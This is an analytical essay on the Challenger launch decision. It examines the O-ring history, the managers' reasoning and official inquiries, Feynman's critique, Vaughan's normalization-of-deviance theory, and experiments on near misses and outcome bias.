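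Mulloy said he was following the engineers' logic to its conclusion. He reasoned that if a joint had to be at least 53°F to be safe, that was true of every shuttle, and NASA might have to stop flying until spring. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he wanted to know whether it was "truly logical" that the shuttle could fly only at 53°F or above.

This is a fair objection to the engineers' reasoning, because their argument against flying outside their experience applied as much to February as to the next morning. But April was an exaggeration. The engineers had taken the 53°F limit from the coldest of the 24 earlier flights, so all of them had met it, including four launched between January and March. Three of those four were within five degrees of the limit, so the rule would have kept NASA from launching on some winter mornings, and more often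 as the flight rate rose, but not for the whole season.

The two readings are compatible. Someone who objects to a rule because it would hold up launches is both making a technical point and worrying about the schedule. Mulloy's complaint about changing the criteria on the eve of a launch is less convincing, because NASA was willing to loosen them. Mulloy knew that the weather in the booster recovery area was outside its advisory limit, and Aldrich went ahead with the launch after hearing this. The House Committee on Science and Technology also found that NASA's managers waived their own launch criteria on launch day without a valid technical reason.

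### Whether the burden of proof moved

Boisjoly and Lund both testified that Thiokol had to prove that the motor would fail. Brian Russell, another Thiokol engineer in the room, disagreed. Robison and colleagues quote him as saying that the call was "very much like a Flight Readiness Review", because they were discussing whether the vehicle was ready to fly in the conditions they expected. Russell had no obvious reason to defend Marshall, since Ebeling, in an interview after the accident, named him among the engineers who had been adamant about the cold at that afternoon's meeting.

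Hardy also thought the discussion was ordinary. Robison and colleagues quote him as saying that no one in their right mind would knowingly accept more risk "for a few hours of schedule".

*The Challenger Accident* reports that two people at Marshall found its position unusual at the time. William Riehl, a materials engineer listening in Huntsville, wrote in his notes that he would never have expected Marshall to want to fly when Thiokol didn't. Cecil Houston, Marshall's resident manager at Kennedy, told a Thiokol colleague that Marshall was usually the more cautious of the two and that the roles had reversed. These remarks are valuable because they come from Marshall's side of the argument, and Riehl's is in writing. But they are about who wanted to launch, and don't establish who had the burden of proof, because even an unusually eager customer can require its contractor to show that the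 hardware is safe.

The best evidence on the standard of proof is Marshall's own defence. Its managers denied asking Thiokol to prove that the joint would fail. *The Challenger Accident* reports that they also said they needed hard data to overturn a rationale NASA had accepted since the second shuttle flight. This put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to wait. Marshall's managers did not see this as a reversal because they thought the joint's safety was already settled and Thiokol was trying to reopen the question, while the engineers thought it had never been settled for a joint at 29°F.

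At the end of the call, Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and took silence as a reason to go ahead. At least one Marshall engineer, Ben Powers, did disagree. He had told his superior that he supported Thiokol completely and that it was too cold to launch, but he did not think it his place to go over his superior's head, and Hardy never heard about his objection. If the people who wanted to launch had been required to argue that the joint would work in the cold, silence would not have met that requirement.

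Mulloy and Hardy had reasons for their confidence, chiefly the secondary ring, so Robison and colleagues go a little too far when they argue that Marshall's managers must have assumed the flight would succeed unless somebody showed that it would fail. Mulloy and Hardy also agreed with the engineers that saving a few hours was not worth any added risk, but they mistakenly treated an added risk that nobody could prove as though it were zero.

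### When a day's wait is worth it

The decision can be written as a comparison of two costs. Let *C* be the cost of waiting and *L* the cost of losing the shuttle. Let *p* be the chance of loss in a cold launch and *q* the chance after waiting for warmer weather. Launching now has an expected cost of *pL*, and waiting has an expected cost of *C* + *qL*. Launching now is better only if

*C* > (*p* − *q*) × *L*

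Launching in the cold is justified only if the harm from waiting is greater than the added chance of a loss multiplied by the harm a loss would cause. This rule doesn't require anyone to show that the cold launch will probably fail.

Statistical estimates from 1989 put the chance of losing the shuttle at 13% at 31°F and 2% at 60°F. If waiting a day would have brought the joint to 60°F at a cost of $2 million, and a lost shuttle cost $2 billion, then launching in the cold saved $2 million but added 11 percentage points to the chance of loss, for an expected cost of 0.11 × $2 billion, or $220 million. The $2 million and $2 billion are round numbers for illustration and put no value on the seven lives.

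Nobody had those percentages on the night, and the managers doubted that the cold mattered at all. Their doubt can go into the calculation. Suppose there is some chance that the engineers are right and the cold adds the full 11 points, and that otherwise it adds nothing:

| Chance that the engineers are right | Expected cost of launching in the cold | Cost of waiting a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $220 million | $2 million |
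| 50% | $110 million | $2 million |
| 10% | $22 million | $2 million |
| 1% | $2.2 million | $2 million |

The two costs are equal if the probability that the engineers were right is about 0.9%. On these assumptions, launching made sense only for someone more than 99% sure that the engineers were wrong. Mulloy and Hardy may have been that confident. Kilminster did not express that confidence in his fax, where he called the temperature data inconclusive. Inconclusive evidence of danger does not make safety nearly certain.

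The result depends on the assumptions, but only large changes to them would overturn it. The break-even chance would rise to 9% if either the cold added only 1.1 points or a day's wait cost $20 million. If both were true, it would rise to 91%, and launching would be reasonable for anyone with moderate doubts about the engineers' case.

The calculation should also include the May deadline. If each day's delay added a 1% chance of missing the launch period for Jupiter, and a year's wait cost $200 million, the deadline would add $2 million to the cost of waiting and raise the break-even chance from 0.9% to 1.8%. This kind of schedule pressure is a legitimate reason to launch, but here it is far too small to decide the matter.

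The assumption that a day would bring warm weather matters more, because most of the value of waiting lay in the warmer air. Waiting would have helped very little if the joint had still been at 35°F. The engineers could not have settled the argument in a day, since their first tests after the accident took more than two weeks and gave misleadingly reassuring results.

### A program that stops for every worry

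Marshall's managers could have answered that this arithmetic would justify too many delays. When a loss costs a thousand times as much as a delay, almost any worry justifies waiting a day, and a shuttle had many parts to worry about. Suppose that 100 teams work on it and that each has a 5% chance, on any given day, of raising a concern it can't quantify. If NASA stopped for every such concern, it could launch on only about one day in 170.

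Some worries would also have been well founded. An inspection after 61-C landed found major brake damage, and the responsible manager at Johnson did not hear of it until the day before 51-L flew. 51-L needed a waiver because it was too heavy for an emergency landing. Delays also create risks by tiring launch crews and leaving less time to prepare for the next flight, as 61-C's delays had done for Challenger's.

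This is a serious argument against stopping for every concern, but a much weaker one against stopping for this concern. It came from the company that built the motor, which had formally recommended against launching, and it involved a part whose failure could destroy the shuttle. The forecast was 24 degrees below anything NASA had flown. Very few of the worries in the example above would share these features, and most could not be resolved by waiting for warmer weather.

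The argument is stronger against a permanent 53°F limit. Such a limit would rule out launches on every colder morning, and many of those mornings would be only slightly too cold. Under the logistic model of ring damage, a launch at 50°F adds roughly a third as much risk as one at 31°F. Someone could reasonably think 53°F is too strict as a standing rule and still want to delay the launch on 28 January.

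Mulloy treated delaying one launch and setting a permanent temperature limit as the same question, and Thiokol had made that easy to do. At 5:45, Thiokol first suggested delaying a single launch by some hours. Three hours later, Lund's chart tied the delay to a minimum temperature that the company could defend only as the lowest it had experience with, and the participants began arguing about whether that minimum made sense. David Acheson, the lawyer on the Commission, thought that Thiokol should have backed its engineers and told NASA to launch only under specific conditions. Thiokol could have done this for 51-L alone and waited for the test results before setting a permanent limit.

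## Explanations from the investigations and from Diane Vaughan's archive study

When Marshall's managers asked for hard data on the night of 27 January, they were defending a judgment NASA had made many times before. Engineers had first seen the booster joint open under pressure in 1977, and the shuttle had since flown 24 times with the same basic design. The physicist Richard Feynman, the sociologist Diane Vaughan and two official inquiries gave different explanations for why NASA kept flying.

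### A joint that opened instead of closing

NASA chose Thiokol in 1973 mainly on cost. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, NASA's evaluators ranked the company last of four bidders for design and development, though they praised its idea of putting two O-rings in each joint. Thiokol modeled its design on the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had one O-ring per joint. The second ring needed a longer tang, which bent more easily.

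In September 1977, Thiokol filled a motor case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The tang and clevis bent apart, and both rings leaked. Thiokol still called the test a success. The same rings had gone through 20 pressure cycles and leaked only in the last few, so Thiokol expected careful assembly and thin metal shims to keep a flight joint from leaking.

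Engineers at Marshall were much more worried. Leon Ray wrote that October that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. He then drafted two memos warning of hot gas leaks and "catastrophic failure", which his branch chief, John Miller, signed in January 1978 and January 1979. The Commission found no reply to either. In February 1979 Ray took the test data to two O-ring manufacturers. According to *The Challenger Accident*, engineers at Parker, which supplied the booster's rings, were surprised that the seal had worked so well and suggested a different kind.

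At this stage, NASA's engineers were criticizing the joint and Thiokol, the contractor, was defending it. Marshall's managers sided with Thiokol because full-size motors kept firing on the test stand without leaking, and because they thought Thiokol knew more about solid rockets than their own staff did. Ray and Miller wanted a better joint on hardware that Thiokol had yet to build, but they never asked NASA not to fly.

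In 1980 a NASA review committee asked for more full-scale tests, including a burst test with one ring removed. NASA replied that the tests it had done or already planned were enough, and the committee accepted this. That November NASA graded the joint Criticality 1R, meaning it had a backup. In the same document, NASA acknowledged that nobody could verify the backup once pressure passed about 40 percent of its maximum. Aldrich told the Commission's investigators that he would have called the joint Criticality 1 based on that wording.

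### Erosion on the second flight and the new label

In November 1981 the second shuttle flight came back with 0.053 inches burned off a primary O-ring. The designers had not expected hot gas to touch the rings. Engineers traced the damage to a hole in the putty, decided that humid weather had made the putty tacky, and planned to refrigerate it before use. Marshall told headquarters about the damage but did not raise it at the Level I review for the next flight or enter it in its own problem-tracking system.

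New pressure tests in 1982 convinced Marshall's managers that Ray had been right about the secondary ring, and in December they reclassified the joint as Criticality 1. Because program rules required a backup, the joint now needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed one on 28 March 1983, a week before the next launch. Aldrich and another Houston manager told the Commission's investigators that NASA had approved the waiver so this flight could go ahead, but Weeks denied any connection. He said people in the program considered the booster "probably one of the least worrisome things we had".

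The new label changed little of what people believed. Glynn Lunney, who ran the program in Houston at the time, told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he had expected the second ring to work unless the dimensions of the parts all happened to add up badly. Neither the critical items list nor the waiver mentions that exception.

A likely fix for the joint was already available. In May 1982 NASA had chosen the company Hercules to develop a lighter booster case, partly because its design had a steel lip that would stop the joint from opening. *The Challenger Accident* reports that Marshall's engineers discussed adding the lip to the steel boosters but decided to wait for tests of the lighter case, which was first fired at full scale in October 1984.

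### How erosion became acceptable

Flight 41-B, in February 1984, had O-ring erosion in a field joint and a nozzle joint. Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could burn away at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring had sealed in the laboratory with 0.095 inches missing. Based on that margin of about 5 percent, NASA approved the next flight and accepted in advance that its rings might erode. A certain amount of erosion was now within limits, though any erosion had previously been a departure from the design.

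Several people objected to the reasoning. Keith Coates, a Marshall engineer, called Thiokol's plans for solving the problem very weak. George Morefield, chief engineer at another booster contractor, thought the shuttle's joint was more likely to fail than the Titan's. Hans Mark, NASA's deputy administrator, agreed to the flight but ordered a formal review of how the joints sealed. Marshall and Thiokol were supposed to finish it by 30 May 1984 but did not present it until 19 August 1985. By then, Mark had left NASA and headquarters had stopped pressing for the review.

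After 51-C, in January 1985, Mulloy urgently requested a full history of the O-ring damage. Thiokol's reply on 8 February was the first readiness presentation to name cold as a factor. The company said low temperature had made blow-by more likely and the next flight could behave the same way. It still judged the condition "not desirable but acceptable", because the erosion was within its margin and the weather before 51-C had been the worst in Florida's history. Mulloy doubted that temperature mattered at all.

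The warning about cold did not reach headquarters. Marshall's Shuttle Projects Office received an 18-page briefing, but the Level I review on 21 February received only a single chart. The chart omitted temperature and called the risk acceptable because of limited exposure and "redundancy", although NASA had formally stopped counting on that redundancy more than two years earlier.

### The nozzle ring that never sealed

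On 25 June 1985, engineers in Utah took apart a nozzle joint from 51-B, which had flown in April. The primary ring had eroded by 0.171 inches and had never sealed. The secondary ring had held, but it had eroded by 0.032 inches, the first erosion anyone had seen on a secondary ring. Under Thiokol's latest model, a primary ring could erode by at most 0.070 inches.

The engineers concluded that the ring had been faulty from the start, which let them keep the model. They had checked this joint for leaks at 100 pounds per square inch, a pressure low enough for the putty to hide a faulty ring, and they concluded that a check at 200 pounds per square inch would detect the next one.

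At a hearing in May 1986, Sally Ride told Mulloy that if the analysis had failed so badly for the nozzle joint, the similar analysis for the field joint should have been suspect too. Mulloy answered that crews were already checking field joints at 200 pounds. That check addressed one way a ring might fail to seal, but it did not cover an intact ring that moved too slowly.

### A constraint and six waivers

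In July 1985 Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee placed a launch constraint on the nozzle joint. A 1980 Marshall letter required a constraint to stay in place until engineers had resolved the problem or had good reason to conclude that it would not occur on the next flight. It also made every open Criticality 1 problem a launch constraint, so Marshall apparently should have imposed one for field-joint erosion too, but it never did.

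Mulloy then waived the constraint for every flight. He told Rogers that a constraint meant a problem had to be "addressed", and Rogers asked whether that meant people had to think about it. Mulloy said no, it meant his team had to show at each readiness review that the latest damage was within experience and that the earlier analysis still held. This was a real procedure, but a weaker test than the one in the 1980 letter. Five of the next six flights had heat damage or erosion at a nozzle joint, and on two of them gas got past the primary ring.

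The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident counted six waivers of the launch constraint before Challenger's final flight, 51-L. It found no record of a waiver for 51-L, the seventh flight under the constraint, because Marshall's tracking system by then listed the problem as closed. Marshall's director of engineering, James Kingsbury, had wanted old problems off the list. Brian Russell of Thiokol drew up 17 reasons for closing the O-ring items, and McDonald sent Marshall the request on 10 December. Asked why he would close a problem he was still trying to fix, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." Marshall's staff marked the items closed on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch. Mulloy and his colleague Lawrence Wear said they had rejected the request and that the entry was a mistake.

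Mulloy later saw the response to 51-B as the turning point. *The Challenger Accident* quotes an interview from two years after his testimony, in which he said that if engineers had made one fatal error, it was accepting a destroyed primary ring and a damaged secondary ring as fit to fly with.

### The summer of 1985

The 51-B ring also alarmed Boisjoly. On 31 July he sent Lund, Thiokol's head of engineering, a memo that *Supporting Materials*, an online teaching collection, reprints in full. He wrote that the company had been wrong to fly "without fear of failure" while it studied new designs. If the same thing happened in a field joint, he wrote, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, because the secondary ring could not keep up with the opening gap. He warned that a failure would be "a catastrophe of the highest order" and would cost lives.

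In his memo, Boisjoly asked for a full-time team with the authority to solve the problem. The team formed on 19 July was unofficial and, in his view, hardly existed. He did not mention temperature or ask Thiokol to stop launches. His manager, Jack Kapp, countersigned the memo. Lund announced an official task force on 20 August.

Two days later, Thompson wrote that the seal problem had "lately become acute" and that "in the mean time flights are continuing". He proposed thicker shims and a slightly fatter O-ring, which in his example would nearly double the squeeze on the ring. Asked later why Thiokol had not switched to the larger ring, Thompson said it might overfill the joints the company sealed in its own factory. People in quality control worried that if the larger ring were used only in the field joints, workers would confuse two rings of almost the same size.

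Between those two memos, on 19 August, Thiokol and Marshall briefed NASA headquarters. They listed every case of erosion, said the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint was the most critical problem, and recommended speeding up the work on a remedy. They also concluded that it was safe to keep flying if crews leak-checked every joint at 200 pounds per square inch and met the assembly requirements. The redesign would take 27 months, and the next shuttle launched eight days after the briefing.

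The people at headquarters who could have grounded the fleet got a thorough account of the joint, but it left out the effect of cold, which mattered most in January. On 9 August Thiokol had sent Marshall the results of the plate test, in which a ring at 50°F failed to recover within ten minutes. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Marshall evidently told Thiokol to remove from its conclusions a sentence saying that lower temperatures made the sealing problem worse. Marshall's managers did not believe the effect was real, since erosion had occurred on warm days too.

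By the autumn, the damage was seen as almost routine. Mulloy told headquarters on 11 December that 61-B had no anomalies, although its nozzle joints had erosion and blow-by. He later explained that the program had accepted the risk and expected erosion, so nobody treated it as an anomaly that had to be resolved before the next flight.

### What the two official inquiries blamed

The Commission treated the accident largely as a failure to pass on warnings. It found a serious flaw in the decision process and was troubled by what it saw as Marshall's tendency to contain serious problems and solve them internally. It thought Mulloy's waivers had compromised safety, and noted that no rule required every level of management to consider such waivers. It also concluded that Thiokol had reversed its advice at Marshall's urging.

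Aldrich's testimony supports much of this. He found that Marshall had never logged O-ring erosion as an anomaly, so the system that should have sent him a report after each flight sent none. The August briefing and the budget for the new booster cases that Marshall ordered that summer had also bypassed his office. NASA's problem-reporting rules did require launch constraints to go to Level II. The Commission was surprised to realise that nobody had mentioned NASA's safety staff in all its hours of testimony.

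The House Committee on Science and Technology read the same evidence but reached a different conclusion about what mattered most. It accepted that Marshall should have passed on the engineers' concerns about temperature, but wrote that the fundamental problem was "poor technical decision-making over a period of several years" by top NASA and contractor personnel, rather than poor communication or inadequate procedures. The Committee said that information about the joint had reached every level of management and that no one had suggested grounding the fleet.

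The August briefing is the best test of these two views, and it partly supports each. Headquarters heard that the field joint lacked a dependable backup and let flights continue, so better reporting alone would not have been enough. The Commission itself said the briefing was detailed enough to require a fix before the next flight. The House Committee's diagnosis therefore better explains why NASA was still flying this joint in 1986. But headquarters did not hear about the cold, which in January was the only reason to treat one launch differently from another, so the Commission's diagnosis better explains why nobody above Marshall questioned flying the joint at 29°F.

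*The Challenger Accident* points out a weakness in both explanations. Investigators who know the outcome tend to pick out the warnings and overlook the reassuring evidence. Ray's memos look prophetic now, but at the time his managers had to weigh them against a series of full-size motors that had fired without a leak. "Poor decision-making" describes the result but does not explain why capable engineers, with tests and reviews to help them, made the same kind of mistake for eight years.

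### Feynman on luck and numbers

Feynman argued in a personal appendix to the Commission's report that NASA had come to treat each safe return as proof that the last risk had been acceptable, and had then lowered its standards a little. At a hearing in April 1986 he called this "a kind of Russian roulette".

In the appendix he attacked the idea of a safety factor for erosion. If a bridge beam cracks a third of the way through under the load the bridge was designed to carry, the design has failed, because the beam should not have cracked at all. Nobody would say the bridge has a safety factor of three. Erosion was likewise a sign that the joint was not working as its designers intended.

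He also looked at how Thiokol predicted erosion. The engineers had fitted a curve to test results, some of which were twice as high as the curve and some half as high. An error of that size could turn a predicted erosion of 0.090 inches into 0.180, nearly double what a ring had survived in the laboratory in 1984.

The appendix is best known for contrasting the engineers' estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle, roughly 1 in 100, with the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that if the managers were right, NASA could launch every day for about 300 years and expect to lose only one shuttle. He found a similar split over the orbiter's main engines. Marshall's engineers put the chance of an engine failure at about 1 in 300, the manufacturer's engineers at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights, about 1 in 68,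 so the engineers' estimate of the chance of losing a shuttle was roughly right and the managers' was too low by a factor of more than a thousand.

The roulette comparison is slightly unfair to Marshall and Thiokol. Their evidence included laboratory tests as well as safe landings, and after each new kind of damage they looked for a cause and changed something. But Feynman was right that the standard loosened. In 1981 no erosion was supposed to occur, in 1984 up to 0.090 inches was acceptable, and in 1985, after a ring lost 0.171 inches, flights continued with a new leak check.

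The House Committee on Science and Technology admitted that it too had perhaps taken each successful mission as a sign that everything behind it was sound.

### What Vaughan found in the archives

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who studies how organisations go wrong, chose Challenger because it looked like a clear case of misconduct. She recalls in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (winter 2025–26) that the Commission's report led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers" who had broken rules to meet a schedule. She read the documents behind the report at the National Archives and interviewed people who had taken part. She wanted to reconstruct how each decision had looked to the people making it, before anyone knew the outcome.

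Vaughan says she found in the documents a clear procedure for making decisions, which NASA had consistently followed. She also came to think the Commission had misunderstood NASA managers' language. Rogers's puzzlement over how Mulloy could "address" a constraint and then waive it is probably a fair example. A waiver was a routine step at NASA with its own reviews, though to an outsider the word sounds like brushing a rule aside.

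Her book, *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), describes a cycle that repeated itself from the early tests onward. The response to 41-B shows how it worked:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger, in this case charred rings.
2. They acknowledged it officially by filing a problem report.
3. They studied it, and calculated that a ring could lose at most 0.090 inches.
4. Managers formally accepted the risk at the readiness review.
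5. The next shuttle, 41-C, came home safely despite erosion at a nozzle joint, gas past an igniter seal and signs of heat on one field-joint ring, and this made the next acceptance easier.

Vaughan called the result the normalization of deviance. The damage departed from what the designers had intended, but after several rounds, each a small step, the people working on the joint no longer saw it as a departure. Signs of danger also tended to come mixed with good news or to look like rare events, as the cold before 51-C did. Later they came so often that they seemed routine.

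Vaughan gave two further reasons why nobody broke the cycle. The first was production pressure. In her account, years of tight budgets and launch targets had made it seem normal to keep flying while engineers worked on a problem, so stopping needed a special justification. She did not think managers had weighed the schedule against the crew's lives and chosen the schedule.

The second was what she called structural secrecy, in which the way an organisation divides its work can hide information even when nobody means to hide it. The 18 pages on 51-C became one chart partly because a Level I review had to cover the whole shuttle. Boisjoly's and Ebeling's complaints about the task force stayed inside Thiokol, and Marshall's booster managers said they had never seen them. Too much information can also hide things, and the House Committee found that NASA's internal reports gave managers so much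 undifferentiated material that they struggled to pick out what was important.

Mulloy's account is close to hers. He told a Senate committee that NASA had seen the problem, tested it and concluded it was an acceptable risk, and that "when we started down that road we were on the road to an accident". Even the Commission accepted that neither Thiokol nor Marshall's project managers believed the erosion was critical.

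### Did people really follow the rules?

Vaughan's claim about rules is well supported for the formal reviews. The House Committee on Science and Technology had already found that the readiness review for 51-L followed established procedure, and had blamed the engineering analysis used in the review.

The claim is weaker for reporting to higher levels. Marshall did not report the launch constraint to Level II, although the rules required it. The House Committee also thought Reinartz might have violated NASA's readiness policy by not telling headquarters about the call with Thiokol. The 1983 cut in reporting requirements could have caused some honest confusion, but it explicitly exempted Criticality 1 hardware. Structural secrecy also does not fully explain why the sentence about temperature disappeared before the August briefing. If *The Challenger Accident* is right, somebody decided to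 remove it.

### Pressure and the 1985 memos

Critics also say that Vaughan lets individuals off too lightly, and two people who opposed the launch describe something harsher than a shared mistake. McDonald told the Commission that he had been put in the position of arguing against launching, and said, "I felt that was pressure." Boisjoly later went further. He wrote in a career summary, reproduced in *Supporting Materials*, that four Thiokol managers "seized control of the meeting" despite his continual objection, and he called what happened at both Thiokol and NASA misbehaviour.

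McDonald's remark is the better evidence because he made it within weeks of the accident, whereas Boisjoly wrote his summary after giving more than 550 lectures on professional ethics and related subjects. Even if both men are right about the pressure, their accounts do not refute Vaughan, because a manager can knowingly put heavy pressure on a contractor and still sincerely believe that the joint will hold. Her theory would be seriously weakened if Mulloy, Hardy or Mason had privately expected the joint to fail, but no testimony or document shows that any of them did.

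The memos are a more serious difficulty, because Ebeling, at least, had not come to see the damage as normal. Boisjoly wrote about loss of life six months before the launch, and Thompson called the problem acute. Ebeling told other members of the task force that Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. When a commissioner asked whether he had voiced this concern, he said, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

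Much of the other evidence from 1985 fits Vaughan's account better than her critics acknowledge. Boisjoly and Thompson wrote as though flights would continue, and asked for staff and better parts. Kapp countersigned Boisjoly's memo, but according to Lund, he said after the January call that he too would have decided to launch. McDonald, who argued hardest at Kennedy for a delay, had signed the December letter asking Marshall to close the O-ring problem. These men worried about the joint but kept working within a system that had accepted it. The forecast for 28 January led several of them to say for the first time that a particular shuttle should not fly.

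So the normalization was real but incomplete, strongest among the managers who presented the joint at readiness reviews and weakest among the few engineers who handled the damaged rings. Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy helps explain why the two groups saw the same joint so differently.

Vaughan argues that asking who erred is less useful than asking what produced the error. In her book, as quoted by Columbia Magazine, she writes that "mistakes themselves are socially organized and systematically produced". If that is right, replacing Mulloy or Mason would have left the cause in place. But this does not mean that nobody was responsible. Mulloy chose not to tell Aldrich about the argument, and Mason chose not to poll his engineers. Either man could have done otherwise without any change in NASA's culture.

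Vaughan's strongest support came from the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003. The findings of the board that investigated it were similar to those on Challenger, though Vaughan sat on the board, so it was not a fully independent check on her theory. She recalls being nervous at a NASA lunch after the board reported, because not everyone there had liked her book. Several people thanked her, and one woman burst into tears and said, "I can't believe we did this again."

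## Experiments on near misses and on managerial framing

Diane Vaughan argued that each safe landing made O-ring damage easier to accept. Her documents aren't enough to isolate the effect of the landings, because budgets, schedules and test results were changing at the same time. Researchers can change one factor and hold the rest fixed in an experiment, but the participants aren't making a real launch decision.

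### Judging a manager who got lucky

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, studied near misses, events where chance helped to avert a failure. They first asked students, NASA employees and NASA contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failed mission. Participants rated the manager about the same after a near miss as after a success, and only a failed mission changed the ratings significantly.

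NASA had treated Thiokol in much the same way, since it did not penalise the company for O-ring damage on flights that returned safely.

The next experiments tested whether near misses also change what people do. In one, students ran a simulated vehicle day by day for payoffs and could consult estimates of wheel damage. In another, judging by the screenshots Dillon and Tinsley published, everyone received data on failures but only one group also read a paragraph about near misses. People who had near-miss information tended to choose the riskier option. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the situation felt less dangerous to these people, even if they had not lowered their estimate of the probability of failure.

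A safe outcome is real evidence, so some extra confidence is reasonable. Someone who considers it equally likely that a damaged joint destroys the shuttle 1 time in 100 or 1 time in 10 should put the risk at 5.5%. The seven flights that returned safely with field-joint damage before Challenger's last launch should lower that estimate to about 4.1%, which is still alarming. If the NASA managers reacted as the students did, they would have felt much safer than that estimate justified, even while accepting it.

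### Disasters that almost happened

Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argued in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that information about earlier lucky escapes can make people underestimate a hazard. According to the release on Newswise, people with such information bought less insurance and were less willing to evacuate, and risk experts reacted like the general public.

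Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* that the effect can also reverse, depending on how people interpret the near miss. Schneier (2015) quotes their finding in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* that people take more risks when they see near misses as "disasters that did not occur". Dillon calls this a "resilient" near miss in *Close encounters*, because it seems to show that the system can cope. In a "vulnerable" near miss, people notice how close they came to harm and are more likely to protect themselves next time.

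In the nozzle joint on 51-B, only the secondary ring held. Engineers could conclude either that the backup had worked or that a single damaged ring had saved the crew. Flights continued on the first view, although Boisjoly took the second in his July 1985 memo.

Dillon also says researchers should study what happens when people who have drawn opposite lessons from near misses have to decide together. This was roughly the situation on the call between Thiokol and Marshall. We can't predict from the experiments on individuals which view would win.

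Evidence from people who have had real near misses is also mixed. *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, a study of agricultural students in Ireland, reviews earlier research on farmers. Some of that research found that a near miss made farmers more cautious, and some found the opposite. Near misses don't reliably make people complacent, so a theory of the Challenger decision needs to explain why people at Marshall became complacent.

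### How well the findings hold up

The 2008 ratings are an example of outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known 1988 experiment on the general bias, following a plan they had registered in advance, and found the same effect. FORRT's database of replications lists this as a success in its entry *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*.

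Outcome bias also appears among professionals with a lot to lose. FORRT's *Sticking with What (Barely) Worked* records two studies, the second published in 2023, which found that professional basketball coaches change their starting line-up more often after narrow losses than after narrow wins. A narrow win and a narrow loss are nearly the same evidence of how well a team played, so comparing them comes close to an experiment. Ferguson (2025), in *When and Why Do Supervisors’ Evaluations Overweight Subordinates’ Performance Outcomes?*, made the same comparison in professional football. Coaches sharply lowered players' ratings after narrow losses, and player turnover tripled. The bias was worse where coaches had to supplement incomplete measurements with their own judgment, as the people assessing the O-rings did.

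Pilots may make the same mistake about close calls, according to a study that Dolan (2019) describes.

These results support the claim that people give too much credit to a lucky outcome, but they do not directly replicate the experiments in which near misses led to riskier choices. One proposed explanation for those choices also now looks doubtful. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) used four studies to connect the effect to how concretely people think about a situation. According to construal level theory, concrete thinking makes people focus on the case in front of them and neglect how often such things fail in general. But *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory*, a 2025 conference presentation, reported attempts to repeat 20 randomly chosen studies of the theory, with 6,513 participants in total, and 19 of those attempts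 failed. This undermines the explanation much more than the near-miss effect itself, which researchers had found before anyone applied the theory to it.

### Carter Racing

Jack Brittain and Sim Sitkin wrote a business-school exercise, *Carter Racing*, that disguises the Challenger decision as a choice about a car race. The team's engine has failed in some earlier races, and the weather on race day is cold. Racing could bring a good payoff or an expensive engine failure, while withdrawing has a large and certain cost.

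One chart shows the temperatures at which engines failed, with no clear pattern. Teachers often hold back the data on races without failures until somebody asks for it. The two sets together show that the engine will almost certainly fail in the cold. The races without failures correspond to the flights without O-ring damage that Thiokol's charts left out.

In 2003 the psychologists Laura Kray and Adam Galinsky used the exercise to test a way of getting groups to look for evidence against racing. Before the exercise, some groups read an unrelated story that prompted them to imagine how events could have turned out differently, which puts people in what psychologists call a counterfactual mind-set. These groups were more likely to look for such evidence and more likely to withdraw from the race.

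This remedy would have been less useful to Thiokol than to students in a classroom, who only have to ask for the data. Boisjoly had already listed the data he needed but had not received it.

In *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019), Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge gave a modified version of the case to graduate students at HEC Paris, a French business school. Each student decided alone and had both charts from the start. The charts had different vertical scales. The researchers analysed the answers of 290 students who were sure they didn't know the case.

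The students had also signed up for a free computer game about a missing neighbour, which teaches players to notice when they are looking only for evidence that supports what they already believe. Some played it before the case and some afterwards, depending on the session they had booked, and nobody told them that the two were connected. Of the students who had not yet played, 72% chose to race. Among those who had, the figure was 59%. (The paper describes this as a 29% reduction, but its own percentages give 19%.)

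Because students chose their sessions, the more careful ones might have played early. The researchers therefore also compared only students who had played within a few days of the case, on either side of it:

| Students compared | Number | Chose to race, untrained | Chose to race, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 290 | 72% | 59% |
| Played within 3 days of the case | 94 | 73% | 48% |
| Played within 2 days | 75 | 76% | 48% |
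| Played within 1 day | 50 | 86% | 50% |

The difference does not shrink as the groups become more alike, which is reassuring. But each row of the table is a subset of the one above it, so the four results are not independent. The researchers also did not register their analysis in advance.

The written explanations suggest how the game helped. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than the others, an average of 1.45 compared with 2.07, but not significantly more arguments against it. They also paid no more attention to temperature. However, the students wrote these explanations after deciding, so they may have been justifying their choice rather than describing how they made it.

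### What students can show about a launch

The most striking result for the Challenger case is that 72% of these students still raced, even though they had the equivalent of the undamaged flights. Those with better grades and higher scores on a reasoning test were no more likely to withdraw. Edward Tufte thought that nobody would have launched after seeing the undamaged flights plotted with the damaged ones. He could fairly reply that the exercise splits the data between two charts, while his single scatterplot would have shown the comparison directly. Still, the result shows that having the data is not enough to stop people from going ahead.

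It also shows that people can make this mistake without a major customer to please or years of getting used to damage, as the students did. This weakens any argument that the launch decision must have come from fear or bad faith, although it can't rule out either motive in the people who made that decision.

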